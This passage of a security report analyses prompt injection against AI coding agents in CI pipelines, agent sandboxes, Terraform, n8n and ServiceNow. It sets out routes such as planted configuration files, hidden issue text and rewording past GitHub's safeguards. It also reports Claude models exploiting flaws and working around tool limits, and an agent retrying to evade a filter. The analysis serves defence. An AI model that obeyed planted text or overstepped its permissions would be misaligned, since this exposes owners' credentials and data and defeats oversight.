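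Their definition is also wider. TaintAWI treats a workflow as protected if only a maintainer can start the agent. Fendley and colleagues still count it as unprotected if an outsider can plant text that the agent will read once the maintainer starts the run. Restricting who can start the run doesn't prevent this, because the maintainer may not see the text (GitHub hides some kinds of comment when it displays a page), or the outsider may change it after the maintainer has looked at it.

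The definition is narrower in another respect, because an attack has to make the agent disclose a credential, reach protected data or send requests on the attacker's behalf. Many of the cases in the earlier count involve a model with no tools whose answer goes to a script, and some of those could produce nothing worse than a misleading comment. The two lists may overlap very little. Adding them together would be a mistake, as would treating the larger number as a correction of the smaller one.

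Fendley and colleagues tested workflows in private copies with fake secrets and harmed no live projects. Like the earlier count, theirs measures how many workflows were open to attack, not how many people tried to attack them.

### Attacks on live workflows

A workflow that looks exploitable may still be safe if the model doesn't follow the outsider's instructions, so testing it requires a real run. *GitInject*, a testing framework, creates a temporary repository, installs a company's published workflow, submits a pull request or an issue with planted instructions, and lets GitHub run the workflow as usual. It then checks what happened in the repository before deleting the repository. Where an attack's success depends on the text of a review, a model judges the text and the researchers check each verdict.

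The researchers tried eleven kinds of attack on five workflows, all of which start without anyone's approval and are built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times per model. Not every attack applied to every workflow, but 15 of the 23 combinations succeeded with at least one model. Each company's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

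The most important result concerns where the planted instructions were. An outsider can put them in the description of a pull request, in the text of an issue, or in a configuration file added to the pull request. Coding agents look for a file with a particular name, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners tell the agent how to work. The run downloads the trial merge, so the agent finds the outsider's version of that file and loads it as guidance from the owners before starting the review.

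| Model | Attacks that worked from the text of a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
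| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models ignored every instruction planted in the text, but seven followed essentially the same instructions when they were in the configuration file. To check that the result didn't depend on the exact wording, the researchers had another model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in the configuration file, and none worked in the text.

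This is a confused deputy in almost the form that Hardy described. The agent receives instructions from both the owners and the contributor, and the program around it labels the contributor's instructions as the owners', so the model has no good way to tell them apart. Training a model to ignore instructions in a pull request's description doesn't help if the same pull request can supply instructions through a channel the model is supposed to obey.

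One of the two configuration-file attacks aimed to steal a credential. In the other, which needed neither a credential nor a command, the pull request contained a security check with a subtle weakness and a configuration file stating that another team reviewed that kind of code. Claude reported the weakness when the file was absent but not when it was present. If a project merges whatever its reviewing agent approves, a stranger who controls the review also controls what enters the main branch, and therefore what every later run executes.

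The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted both configuration-file attacks, while Google's followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. For the test of Google's agent, the researchers also replaced the trigger in Google's published workflow with `pull_request_target`, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the Google key from a run on an outsider's pull request. Google documents this option with a warning.

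Another attack worked against all four companies' agents with little deception. The attacker opens a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and asks for a long answer. Each attempt cost the repository's owner up to $1.11 in model fees, at no cost to the sender. Even when the agent refused, the run cost $0.32 because the model had to read the text before refusing.

### What five attempts can show

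On GitHub, all five repetitions of each attack gave the same result, but five repetitions leave the true success rate uncertain. By the 95% interval that *GitInject* reports, an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 57%.

An attack that failed in every test may still work against a real project. If an attack succeeds on one attempt in ten and attempts are independent, a test of five attempts has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of finding nothing. An attacker who tries twenty times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once. Opening another issue is free, so an attacker can easily make twenty attempts, although a maintainer might notice them. The zeros in the table are good evidence that models treat the two channels differently, but weak evidence that a project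 can safely let an agent with valuable credentials read strangers' pull requests.

The researchers also tried two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They wrote their own workflows for both, so they didn't test any agent that GitLab sells. The attack through the configuration file worked in all five runs on each platform, as it had on GitHub. The attack through text in the pull request failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face it stole a token in all five runs and changed a review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't keep the contributor's text separate from the owners' instructions, but they didn't examine it closely enough to confirm this.

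### Why simulations missed the attacks

Researchers usually test agents against prompt injection in a simulation, where a program intercepts each command and returns an invented result. *GitInject* compared its live results with the predictions of three benchmarks that work this way, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. The comparison covered 69 combinations of attack, model and task, and the attack succeeded in real runs for 14 of them.

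| Benchmark | Real attacks it missed | Blocked attacks it predicted would work | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |

Most of these attacks targeted something that exists only on a real runner, such as the job token that the checkout step saves to disk. In a simulation without that token, a model may follow the planted instructions exactly and find nothing, so the benchmark records a failed attack. The opposite errors, where AgentDojo's results predicted success but the attack failed on GitHub, came from protections that a simulation lacks. On GitHub, the sandbox hid the credential or blocked the network connection.

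The two benchmarks that detected no attacks had higher overall agreement than the third, because most of the attacks failed and a test that always predicts failure will usually be right. None of the three was built to imitate a pipeline, and adding a realistic runner would presumably improve them. Until then, a model's good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that it is safe in a workflow that holds credentials.

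An attack can fail in a live run for reasons unrelated to the model. The researchers asked Claude to suggest attacks, and it proposed one on a workflow in which an agent repairs failed tests. Planted text would reach the agent through the error log and persuade it to point a release tag at unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs when the researchers submitted the change from the repository owner's account. When they submitted it from an outsider's fork, the repair workflow never started, because GitHub doesn't supply information that the workflow needs to run.

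The attack did not meet the condition that the run must happen, and the researchers dropped it because only someone who can push to the repository could use it. Many coding agents can push, so in a project where one agent writes code and another repairs failed tests, a mistake or a planted instruction in the first agent's work could reach the second through the log.

### Reported flaws and how vendors answered

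Security researchers reported individual cases for some months before anyone counted them. In December 2025, the security company Aikido described the general pattern in agentic workflows and called it PromptPwnd. It said at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected but did not name them. Its main example was the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, where an agent that sorted new issues had two Google credentials and a job token with write access.

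Google's workflow stored the issue's title and text in environment variables, which prevents script injection. But the workflow then gave the text to a model, which followed the instructions in it. Daelman demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days.

That fixed one workflow, but Wang and colleagues later found the same kind of path in an example workflow that Google publishes with its Gemini CLI Action for other projects to copy. Google has since fixed that one too.

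In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published an attack called Comment and Control. (Guan also worked on the larger of the two counts, which uses the same name.) According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. In each case, text in a pull request, issue or comment led the agent to find credentials and publish them on GitHub. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person would have seen an ordinary request, because the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

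The companies confirmed the findings and responded in different ways:

| Company | Assessment or change | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the problem critical and stopped the agent from using one particular tool | $100 |
| Google | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions | $1,337 |
| GitHub | Called it a known limitation of the architecture | $500 |

Guan told SecurityWeek that none of this changed the underlying arrangement, in which an agent reads strangers' text where it also has powerful tools and secrets. Google's warnings go into the same prompt as the text they warn about. Anthropic's change removed a tool this attack had used, but left a reviewing agent with others it didn't need. Guan hadn't tried to defeat the Anthropic fix, so the view that the attack would still work with different wording is an untested judgement.

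The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory, so users of older versions had no notice of the risk. An advisory matters more for a packaged action than for a website, which its owner can fix for everyone at once. Some projects deliberately keep an action at one version and need a reason to update it.

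### The Claude Code Action flaw

Claude Code Action looked much safer in the counts because, by default, it runs only for people who can write to the repository. But *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that this check let every GitHub App through, regardless of its permissions. Anyone can register an app, and an app can open an issue in a public repository where nobody has installed it, but the check relied on the assumption that only a repository's administrators could have brought an app in.

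A stranger could therefore start the agent in one of its two modes, and the agent would treat the stranger's text as a trusted request. The run could obtain a token for Anthropic's GitHub App, which by default can change code and workflow files. Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the thousands of projects that run it, much as the tj-actions attacker did by moving tags. RyotaK demonstrated the flaw with a harmless test commit.

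RyotaK reported the vulnerability on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. A related problem took until spring to fix. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, switched off the check on who could start the agent because it was meant to sort strangers' issues. Anthropic's documentation described that setting as risky and suitable only for workflows with very limited permissions. RyotaK argues that even the suggested minimum, permission to edit issues, was too much because it would let an attacker rewrite a trusted person's issue after that person had passed the check and before the agent read the text.

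Anthropic changed the action to ignore issues and comments edited after a run is triggered. It also removed credentials from the environment of the commands that Claude runs, and stopped publishing a summary of each run by default because the summary could contain secrets. It rated the severity of the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800. RyotaK, who by June had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises against letting people without write access start the action.

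RyotaK's timeline also lists the unauthorised Cline release in February as a case of someone exploiting a similar setting, though the intruder's route is unconfirmed.

### GitLost

GitHub launched its own product for agentic workflows in 2026. Owners write instructions in plain language, and GitHub converts them into a workflow. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that isolates the agent, limits what it can produce and keeps thorough logs. In July, Levi, of the security company Noma, described in *GitLost* a way to make such an agent publish the contents of a private repository.

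The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. A stranger wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's request for a file from a private repository. The agent fetched the file and put it in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards were meant to prevent this, but Levi found after repeated attempts that a small change in wording got past them.

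Each of the agent's permissions was reasonable for some task. Reading private code helps an agent answer technical questions, and a helpful agent needs at least to post comments. Together, the two permissions gave the agent authority to publish anything the organisation had stored, and gave some of that authority to anyone who could open an issue. Limiting the agent's output to a comment didn't help, because the file appeared in the comment.

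Noma rated the vulnerability critical. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) emphasises the workflow's settings instead. That seems the fairer description of how the agent got access, since somebody had to let an agent that answers the public read private repositories. Noma used its own repositories in the demonstration, and the published evidence doesn't show how many organisations had chosen the same settings. But GitHub's safeguards failed, and an owner might reasonably have relied on them.

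The same disagreement came up over Claude Code Action. Tenable (2026), a security company, reported a separate flaw in it on February 12, 2026. The next day, an automated reply classed the report as a configuration issue. After Tenable objected, Anthropic reopened the report as low severity, then raised it to medium ten days after the original report. Anthropic later fixed the flaw in the action's code. Whether a fault counts as the owner's or the vendor's decides who has to repair it, which matters because a vendor can change the default for thousands of workflows, while an owner's repair fixes one.

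GitHub has built one control that limits which text the agent receives. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks material by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. An owner can set a minimum rank, and the agent receives nothing below it. With the minimum at "approved", an agent in a public repository would see issues from the project's members and collaborators, but not an issue from a stranger, like the one in GitLost. An agent that answers the public can't use that setting unless a maintainer first endorses each issue, and by then the maintainer has read it and could have added the label.

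## The same pattern outside CI pipelines

Systems other than CI pipelines also act on what another program has written. A code editor may run a project's saved tasks, and a server may prepare changes to a company's cloud machines whenever someone proposes them. In each case, an agent with few rights may be able to write something that a program with more rights acts on. Whether the agent gains anything depends on the same three conditions.

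| Automation | What the agent writes | What acts on it | Whose privileges apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Project files and settings | The editor, Git, a build tool or the agent's own program, outside the sandbox | The developer's |
| Infrastructure planning | Files that describe servers and networks | A planning tool, often as soon as a pull request opens | The planning server's, usually including cloud credentials |
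| Cluster controller | Files that describe what should be running | A controller that copies them into the cluster | The controller's |
| Business workflow | A message, an email, a form or a record | A workflow with stored credentials | Those of the accounts its owner connected |
| Another agent | Text, or a request for help | A second agent with different tools | Often those of the person who started the first agent |

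### Files that run on a developer's machine

A coding agent on a laptop often works in a sandbox that lets it change files only in the project folder. The developer's other programs read the same folder, but they run outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions, which may include access to keys for servers, cloud accounts and package registries.

Files in a project folder can cause several development tools to run code. An editor can run a task, which is a command saved in the project's settings, when the developer opens the folder. Git, the program that records versions of the code, runs scripts called hooks at set moments, such as just before it saves a commit. Coding agents also have hooks, for example at the start of a session. A package manager may run installation code from any library on the project's list.

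Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the tests run whenever the project opens. The agent writes an editor task that does this, and the sandbox allows the write because the file is inside the project folder. When the developer opens the project the next morning, the editor runs the task with the developer's credentials. Tests that the agent had run only in isolation can now reach the company's database, even though no attacker was involved.

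Most of the published research concerns attackers. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, had found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions over six months, which he named IDEsaster. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline, and 24 of the flaws had CVE identifiers, which are used in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editors, and Marzouk said that several worked on every AI editor tested. Some of the attacks aimed to steal data, so not all of the flaws are examples of second-order execution.

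In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven further findings. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe flaws in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file in the project that another program later executed outside the sandbox. Two public records from February 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), describe the same kind of failure in Cursor and in Anthropic's Claude Code. The six cases differ mainly in which program picked up the file:

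| Product | What the agent could write | What executed it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Git's settings for the project, including hooks | Git, the next time a hook applied | Fixed in version 2.5 |
| Claude Code | A settings file that didn't exist when the session began | Claude Code, when it restarted | Fixed in version 2.1.2 |
| Cursor | Hook settings meant for Claude Code | Cursor, when the agent finished its turn | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
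| Cursor | The project's own copy of the Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension, while looking for interpreters | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder with an unusual name | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | An editor task | The editor, without anyone asking it to | Downgraded in severity |

The Claude Code flaw was that the sandbox made one settings file read-only but protected a similar file only if it already existed. Code in the sandbox could therefore create the missing file and put hooks in it. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) describes the third case, in which Cursor ran hooks written for a different company's agent without asking the user specifically about them. A developer who had checked all of Cursor's own settings would not have found these hooks.

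Another of Pillar's findings did not require a planted file. Docker Desktop runs containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need, and it accepts requests from other programs on the same machine. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI restricted their agents but still let them send requests to Docker. Docker had wide access to the machine and carried out actions that the agent could not take directly, which makes it a confused deputy.

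The last two findings are closer to ordinary sandbox failures. Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything its makers had not forbidden, and Codex approved a Git command by its name without checking what the command's options would do. Better isolation around the agent would have helped much more with these two than with the four planted files, which the sandbox was meant to allow, although news coverage calls all seven findings "escapes".

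Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* also describes this weakness in several command-line agents. A sandboxed agent changes a trusted file, and something outside the sandbox later processes it.

Vendors disagree about how serious this is. Google downgraded both Antigravity findings because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a repository containing planted instructions, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them. At least one of Anthropic's flaws had a similar precondition. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a July 2026 flaw in how Claude Code handled Git folders, which an attacker could exploit reliably only if the user cloned a malicious repository. This precondition is a weak reason to leave a flaw open, since developers clone strangers'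 repositories every day and often use an agent to find out what is in them.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tested several defences against 74 scripted attacks. Eight of the attacks left a file for another tool to run later, and all eight succeeded against a combination of approved commands and a command sandbox, which approximates what commercial agents use. Because the attacks were scripted, the test shows what the sandbox permits but doesn't measure how often a model would write such a file.

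### NVIDIA's rule on configuration files

On January 30, 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* for companies that use coding agents. It calls three sandbox controls mandatory: blocking network connections except to known sites, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere, including inside the project.

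The third control addresses second-order execution. NVIDIA explains that many products sandbox only the agent's command-line tools. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, and so do local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools and start from a command in a settings file. NVIDIA therefore says that people should edit these files by hand, and that the editor should not give them the option to approve an agent's changes.

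This would have blocked most of the planted files in the table. It would also have stopped the agent that the developer asked to set up a task, which is a drawback for teams that use agents to configure new projects. NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. This restricts the program that executes the file, so it depends less on someone having listed every dangerous file in advance.

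As with locked workflow files in a repository, the agent can still edit a build script or a test that the developer will later run. Commey concludes that the only way to judge whether such an edit is safe is to review it.

### Why a plan can execute code

Many companies describe their servers, databases and networks in text files and use a tool to make the real systems match. HashiCorp's Terraform, a widely used tool for this, works in two stages. The "plan" stage compares the files with what exists and lists the changes it would make, and the "apply" stage makes them.

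The split between plan and apply seems to suit an agent well, because a plan sounds read-only. A company could let the agent open a pull request and see the plan, while allowing only its engineers to apply it.

To write the list, however, Terraform must first check what exists. It loads providers, which are plug-ins that communicate with a particular cloud service, and reads data sources, which look up facts it needs. A provider is a program, and the files under review determine which providers Terraform loads. One official data source also runs an outside program and uses its output. So before anyone has seen a plan, Terraform can run code chosen by whoever wrote the files.

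HashiCorp's *Security model* states that, for security purposes, permission to plan is equivalent to permission to write. Both the plan and apply stages can run arbitrary code in the same environment, with access to all the variables stored for that set of infrastructure, which can include cloud passwords.

Atlantis, an open-source server that runs Terraform for pull requests, makes the first condition easy to satisfy. Atlantis' *Security* says that the server runs `terraform plan` automatically unless the owners turn that off, and that it usually runs on a machine with credentials for the infrastructure. It also warns that an attacker could submit a pull request with a malicious provider or an external data source. Anyone who can open a pull request Atlantis accepts, including an agent, can start the run, choose code for it and use credentials they were never given.

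Engineers at DoorDash, the delivery company, found that requiring approval before the apply stage didn't solve this, because the code runs earlier, during the plan, with the same privileges and in the same environment. The security company Snyk has published a demonstration of the same route, starting from a pull request.

The two stages still protect against mistakes. HashiCorp says that the separate plan permission exists to prevent accidental runs. If an agent wrongly deletes a database from the files, the plan will show the deletion and an engineer can stop it. But an agent that follows planted instructions, or looks for a way round a restriction, may succeed during the plan itself, before an engineer can step in. The split therefore works well for a company that trusts its agent's intentions but not its accuracy, provided that no outsider's text reaches the agent.

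### Controllers that copy a repository into a cluster

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Controllers such as Argo CD and Flux compare a cluster with a repository and change the cluster to match when they differ. An agent might add a file to the repository that specifies a new version of a program and gives it access to a certain password. The controller then makes this change using its own rights over the cluster, which may be very broad.

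The controller can check the repository on a timer, so the repository doesn't have to start anything. GitHub's rule against loops and its approval step for Copilot's workflows therefore don't affect the controller. An auditor who reads every workflow file in the repository will not find the controller, since its settings may be in the cluster or in another repository.

The cluster is usually protected because the controller follows only the main branch, so the agent's change has no effect until someone merges it. A team removes this protection if it points the controller at a branch the agent can push to, or has the controller create a temporary preview of every pull request. A preview may be harmless if it runs in a separate cluster without real passwords, but in the main cluster it could let unreviewed code connect to production services.

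A wrong number in the file may be enough to cause harm here, whereas in a test pipeline the agent has to write code that does harm when it runs. The file can set how many copies of a program to run or how much storage to keep, and the controller will apply those values as written.

### Workflows with stored credentials

n8n is a platform on which people connect business software without writing much code. They build a workflow out of nodes, each of which performs one step, such as reading an email or updating a database. The owner gives n8n a credential for each service, and a node uses that credential whenever the workflow runs, whoever caused it to run.

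Outside CI pipelines, agents usually set off automation by writing data. Suppose a support agent can edit customer records but can't make payments. When an order's status in those records changes to "cancelled", a workflow refunds the customer through the company's payment account. The agent therefore has some authority over the payment account, even though its permissions cover only the customer database. It could trigger a refund by mistake if it misreads a complaint and changes the order's status.

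The risk grows when the workflow itself contains an agent, because text in a record can then change which actions the workflow takes. In their study of hijackable GitHub workflows, Fendley and colleagues also examined all 9,154 templates in n8n's public gallery, which are ready-made workflows for others to copy. They found eight that an outsider could hijack through two of n8n's official nodes.

The outsider was assumed to have no account in the n8n workspace and no way to start, edit or approve workflows by hand, but could still send an email or chat message, submit a form, or update a record in a connected service. Many office agents have these same abilities, so the results apply to them as well as to outsiders.

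In one of the eight templates, people ask questions about a database in a chat window and an agent writes the queries. An outsider could send a chat message that made the agent run a query they chose. In another, a security assistant on the messaging service Telegram had a tool for running commands on the machine that hosted n8n, and a message could reach that tool. The study found no safeguards in either template's agent instructions or in the software around the agent.

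Eight in 9,154 is about 0.09%, far below the share that the same study found on GitHub, but that doesn't show that n8n is safer. The templates are examples that may have thousands of users or none, and many companies build workflows that never appear in the gallery. The study doesn't report how many of the templates contain an agent. The count shows that the failure occurs on a second platform but gives little idea of how common it is in businesses.

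### Agents that enlist other agents

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to handle internal work such as IT support. Agents on its Now Assist platform can find one another and pass on parts of a task. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had found that this feature could turn a harmless request into an attack.

Costello created a user who could file support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The user filed a ticket with instructions planted in its description. An administrator then asked an agent that categorises tickets to deal with it. The agent followed the instructions and enlisted a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled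 throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send records out by email.

Both agents in this case had the same rights over data, so the common description of a weak agent recruiting a powerful one is true only of their tools. Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The low-privileged user gained those rights by writing text and waiting for an administrator's agent to read it.

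ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. Agents published to the same channel automatically join one team, and published agents can discover one another unless someone changes that setting.

Because of these defaults, an organisation can end up with this arrangement even if it follows every instruction it has read. When an administrator publishes a record-editing agent, the ticket-sorting agent can bring about more too, even though nobody has changed it. Costello says users often don't realise the platform has grouped their agents.

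Costello advises dividing agents into small teams for specific tasks and requiring a user's approval before tools change records or send email. Separate teams would have kept the ticket-sorting agent from finding the second agent. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors such agents, but neither measure requires it.

The alternative, giving an agent its own credentials, has the opposite weakness. Goel describes a company assistant that can read all of the company's code, no matter who is asking. An employee who can't open a private repository could ask the assistant to fetch a file from it, and so could anyone who had stolen that employee's account. GitLab's composite identity prevents this by checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

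Delegation can happen without a feature designed for it. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes a developer's machine on which one coding agent's activity sets off a second agent that is watching the project's files.

### Incidents, demonstrations and design

Attacks through CI pipelines have had real victims, including users of TanStack and Cline. The cases from these other systems are weaknesses that researchers found or tested, and none is a confirmed attack on a real organisation. MITRE's entry for the Cursor flaw listed no known exploitation when it appeared in February 2026. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, describes AppOmni's work on ServiceNow as "risk research, not an incident report".

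The demonstrations vary in how close they came to real use. Pillar and AppOmni reproduced their findings in the actual products, and several vendors confirmed them by issuing fixes. Fendley and colleagues ran real n8n templates, but with mock credentials. A public demonstration and warnings from HashiCorp and Atlantis leave little doubt that a Terraform plan can execute code, though none of them involves an AI agent. The cases of the cluster controller, the refund workflow and Goel's company assistant are inferred from how such systems work.

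The lack of reported incidents is least reassuring for developers' machines. Cohen and colleagues note that one program on such a machine can pick up another's file within the same user session, without a network connection or any record of the handover. The observation is sound, though Pillar sells a product to fill that gap. Researchers could look for signs of an intruder at Cline because the project's pipeline runs were public, but outsiders have no such record to examine for a developer's laptop.

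## What AI agents change

A sceptic can argue that agents add nothing new. Hardy's compiler overwrote its billing file decades before language models could run shell commands, and attackers were poisoning pipelines before coding agents became common.

The known cases strongly support this view. The tj-actions attacker reached thousands of projects through a build script, a workflow file and some movable tags, without needing AI at any step. If Cline had used a careless script that pasted issue titles into a shell instead of an agent, a stranger could still have run code there, poisoned the cache and reached the nightly release. Most of the fixes are also old. GitHub's limit on cache writes blocks the direct route at Cline whether an agent or a script handles the issue. According to the alert on Openwall, even hackerbot-claw, which presented itself as an AI agent, succeeded by abusing "common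 misconfigurations".

Goel reaches a similar conclusion from studying agents, and attributes many of their risks to tools with too many privileges rather than to novel vulnerabilities. Goel sorts the risks into six categories, and most have a counterpart in automation that involves no AI:

| Goel's category | What goes wrong | A counterpart without an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | The agent has tools or rights that its task doesn't need | Workflows with full write access that they never used |
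| Ambient authority leakage | Commands inherit whatever credentials the environment holds | Hardy's compiler, which used the engineers' licence on a customer's behalf |
| Indirect secret exposure | A secret gets out through a log or an error message | The credentials that the tj-actions attack printed into logs |
| State persistence and propagation | A change outlasts the session and affects later work | The poisoned cache at Ultralytics |
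| Composition and chaining | Steps that are harmless alone do harm together | A privileged run that executes an unprivileged run's artifact |
| Prompt injection | Text in the material overrides the agent's instructions | Script injection, in part |

Prompt injection fits least well because a workflow can keep an issue's title out of a script, but an agent has to read the title to do its job.

The sceptic is right that an agent can reach no further than any other actor with the same permissions. In the toy example from the start, an agent with two permissions effectively had seven, and a script or a trainee with the same two would also have had seven. But seven is an upper bound, and owners have always relied on most programs using far fewer. A formatting script with write access to a whole repository only formats files, because that is all its author wrote it to do. How an agent uses the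 same access depends on what it reads and what it decides to do.

### Goel's experiment

Goel tested what an agent does with more access than it needs. The agent, built on GPT-5.1, had tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards and ten times with a safeguard chosen for that scenario. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data out.

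| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs only file tools, but a shell is available | A list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 (17–69%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 7, then 6 |
| Repository files contain planted instructions | A content filter | 9 of 10 (60–98%) | 5 of 10 (24–76%) | 10, then 10 |
| The agent's environment contains secrets | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 10, then 10 |
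| A pipeline's scripts send secrets out | A policy check | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 10, then 10 |

The ranges are 95% Wilson limits, which show the underlying rates reasonably compatible with a small sample. Ten unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and none out of ten with a rate as high as 28%. Even so, the policy check clearly made a difference in the pipeline scenario. The evidence for the content filter is much weaker, because a gap as wide as nine against five would appear by chance about one time in seven if the filter had no effect.

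Goel's scenarios are synthetic and the experiment covers one model, so the percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in real companies. They also don't separate the agent's contribution from the pipeline's. In the pipeline scenario, the scripts themselves leaked the secrets, so a timer that started the same scripts would presumably have caused a leak every time too, and the policy check would have protected against those leaks as well.

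In this small test, the content filter was the only safeguard aimed at a weakness specific to language models, and it helped only partly, with half the runs still unsafe. Goel explains that planted instructions are hard to tell from legitimate input when they are in material the agent needs for its task. Established safeguards worked well against the older problems. The filter also added about 54 minutes to the run time because the agent kept retrying to get around the filtered content, whereas the policy check saved about three and a half minutes by cutting exploratory tool calls.

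### Text that a script would ignore

Because an agent may act on ordinary sentences, an attacker no longer has to find a place where a programmer forgot to handle quotation marks. The chance that planted instructions work at least once depends on the model and the number of attempts. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) cites estimates for three of Anthropic's models. With 100 attempts, an attacker had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% after ten attempts.

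If every attempt had the same independent chance, the figure for Opus 4.6 would mean about one success in 400. That is a good result for a model that sorts bug reports without access to credentials, but it is less reassuring for one that can reach a publishing key, since a stranger can open issues for free. The risk is also unfamiliar to people who maintain pipelines. They can find and fix an injection flaw in a script, but with a model they are left with a failure rate that changes with each new model and style of attack.

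### Choosing the next step

A script's author decides in advance what the script will do after each step, and a reviewer can read those decisions, whereas an agent makes them as it works. In Miller's analysis of authority, an upper bound on the effects a program can cause may include effects that cannot happen, and knowing how the intermediate programs behave makes it possible to rule those out. An agent's source code reveals much less about its behaviour than a script's does, so owners may have to assume that every effect within the bound is possible.

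Agents sometimes take actions their owners never intended, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups such actions by its Claude models into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

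None of the four categories involves a downstream pipeline. The last comes closest: Claude used an outside service to get around a restriction on its own tool, but the service did not run code with extra privileges on Claude's behalf.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary, most of the cases in the report were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, none of which called for an attack. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. An agent that behaves the same way could well try to use the CI pipeline to get around its sandbox.

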